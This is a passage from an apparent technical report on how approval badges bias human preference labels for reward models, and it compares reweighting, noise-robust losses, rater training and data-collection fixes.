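The language model was right 42.4% of the time before this training, so the judge's weights improved its accuracy as well as preventing damage. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for equal weights. But its 8-point gain over the model's score before training wasn't statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions.

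These effects are large, but the method depends on the judge detecting the bias. All 21 types of bias that the CogBias judge detected with over 85% accuracy improved by more than 80 points, while the four it detected with under 55% accuracy improved by at most one point.

An approval badge would probably belong with those four, because a judge that isn't shown the badge can't distinguish a rater who followed it from one who chose the same answer on its merits. The judge could flag a rater's choice of an answer with the wrong legal deadline, but that mistake wouldn't show that the rater had followed the badge. It would also miss the effect on close pairs, where the badge matters most. The judge might also be biased toward certain styles, in which case its weights would add a new bias.

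Giving the judge the interface log would help, but a developer who has the log hardly needs a judge. If the cue weight γ is constant, the developer can restore the odds that blind raters would have produced by multiplying the loss by e^(−γ) only for labels that agree with the badge. With a γ of 0.69, those labels count half as much as the others. Weighting can work here, unlike for search clicks, because a rater who rejects the badged answer has chosen the other one, and that choice also enters the loss.

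The weight has to depend on the rater's choice, because reducing the weight of every badged pair equally would leave a 67–33 split unchanged. Horter and colleagues found something similar on BRU. Weights based only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias gave 9.4% correct answers, compared with 54.6% for weights based only on the chosen response.

### Why methods for random noise don't help

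Several training methods are designed to handle wrong labels, but most assume that the errors are random. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for labels that flip at a given rate. Random flips move every recorded preference towards 50%, and the method reverses that shift. If 20% of labels flip and 62% of the recorded labels favour answer A, the true share must be 70%.

Correcting for random noise can make a badge's effect worse. Suppose 40% of blind raters would choose answer A, and a badge raises this to 57%. A correction for 20% random noise would raise the 57% to about 62%, because it assumes that noise has shrunk a real majority. Since the badge reversed the ranking, the correction would make the reward model favor the wrong answer more strongly.

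*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows for label errors that are more common in one direction. It uses loss functions for which the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite add up to a constant. It proves that minimising such a loss on noisy labels leads to the same ranking as clean labels would, provided each error rate is below one half and doesn't depend on what the pair contains.

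One of their motivating examples is an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality, which is close to deferring to a badge. In their model, "direction" means whether the first or second response in the pair should have won, but this annotator's errors depend on which response GPT-4 wrote. If the annotator always chooses GPT-4, the error rate is zero when GPT-4's response is better and 100% when it is worse, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Badges similarly produce errors in favour of particular answers, and a loss function can't distinguish these errors from real preferences without data on where the badges appeared.

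### Training, accountability and slower judgments

Developers can also try to train raters to ignore the badge. Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that training can change how people choose, although none tested a source cue. In one, they taught people a rule for comparing routes in a delivery game and then had them judge routes in a different game. People who had learned to add up the points earned along a route applied that rule in the second game. Those who had learned to work out how far a route fell short of the best possible play didn't, and they reported more trouble concentrating. The evidence is weak because each group had only ten people, but it suggests that a rule for ignoring badges should be simple.

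The researchers also tried changing only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path people preferred shifted choices slightly in the intended direction (p < .05). In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted choices towards another. A developer that asks "Which answer would you choose if neither had a badge?" should therefore test whether the wording works. Ito and Kashima cite a more encouraging study by Hube and colleagues, in which telling crowd workers to keep any biases out of their judgments reduced the influence of strong opinions.

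Giving raters practice with feedback seems more promising than warning them. The developer could show them answers that have a reviewer's approval badge but contain planted errors, then tell them what they missed. Too many such examples would teach raters to distrust good reviewers, so the practice set should also include answers that deserved approval.

The effect of accountability should depend on what raters are accountable for. If their standing depends on agreeing with a reviewer or the majority, they have a reason to copy, as Community Notes users apparently did. Checking their labels against pairs with known answers, including some where the worse response has the badge, rewards them for reading instead. Asking raters to support their choice with a specific passage might also help, though people can invent reasons for choices they didn't make.

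Slowing raters down is easy but unlikely to be enough. Horter and colleagues note that time pressure makes people more prone to cognitive biases, so developers should at least avoid imposing it. But workers in Zhu and colleagues' study took a median of three to four minutes per task, and the labels still had a large effect. Even if a developer sets a minimum time on the page, raters may not spend it reading.

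### An order of choice for a team collecting data

The options below are in order of preference, and each is for a team that can't use the ones before it. A team can combine any of them with training and careful wording.

1. *Hide the cue.* Collect reviewers' choices separately and combine them with the blind labels afterwards.
2. *Delay it.* If raters need to see the approval, save their first choice, train on that choice, and reveal approvals at the end of a batch.
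3. *Randomise it.* If raters must see the cue while choosing, log what appeared on each screen and hide or move the cue on a small random share of pairs. Fit the cue weight during training, and use pairs with known answers to check whether raters are also reading less carefully.
4. *Re-rate a sample.* For labels that already exist, have new raters judge some of the pairs blind. The fall in the badged answers' win rate gives an estimate of the cue weight, which the developer can subtract during training. If only a few per cent of pairs had a badge on just one answer, dropping them is simpler.
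5. *Search for suspicious labels.* Without a log, an AI judge or influence functions can suggest which labels to re-rate first. A low suspicion score doesn't clear a label, since neither method can see what was on the rater's screen.
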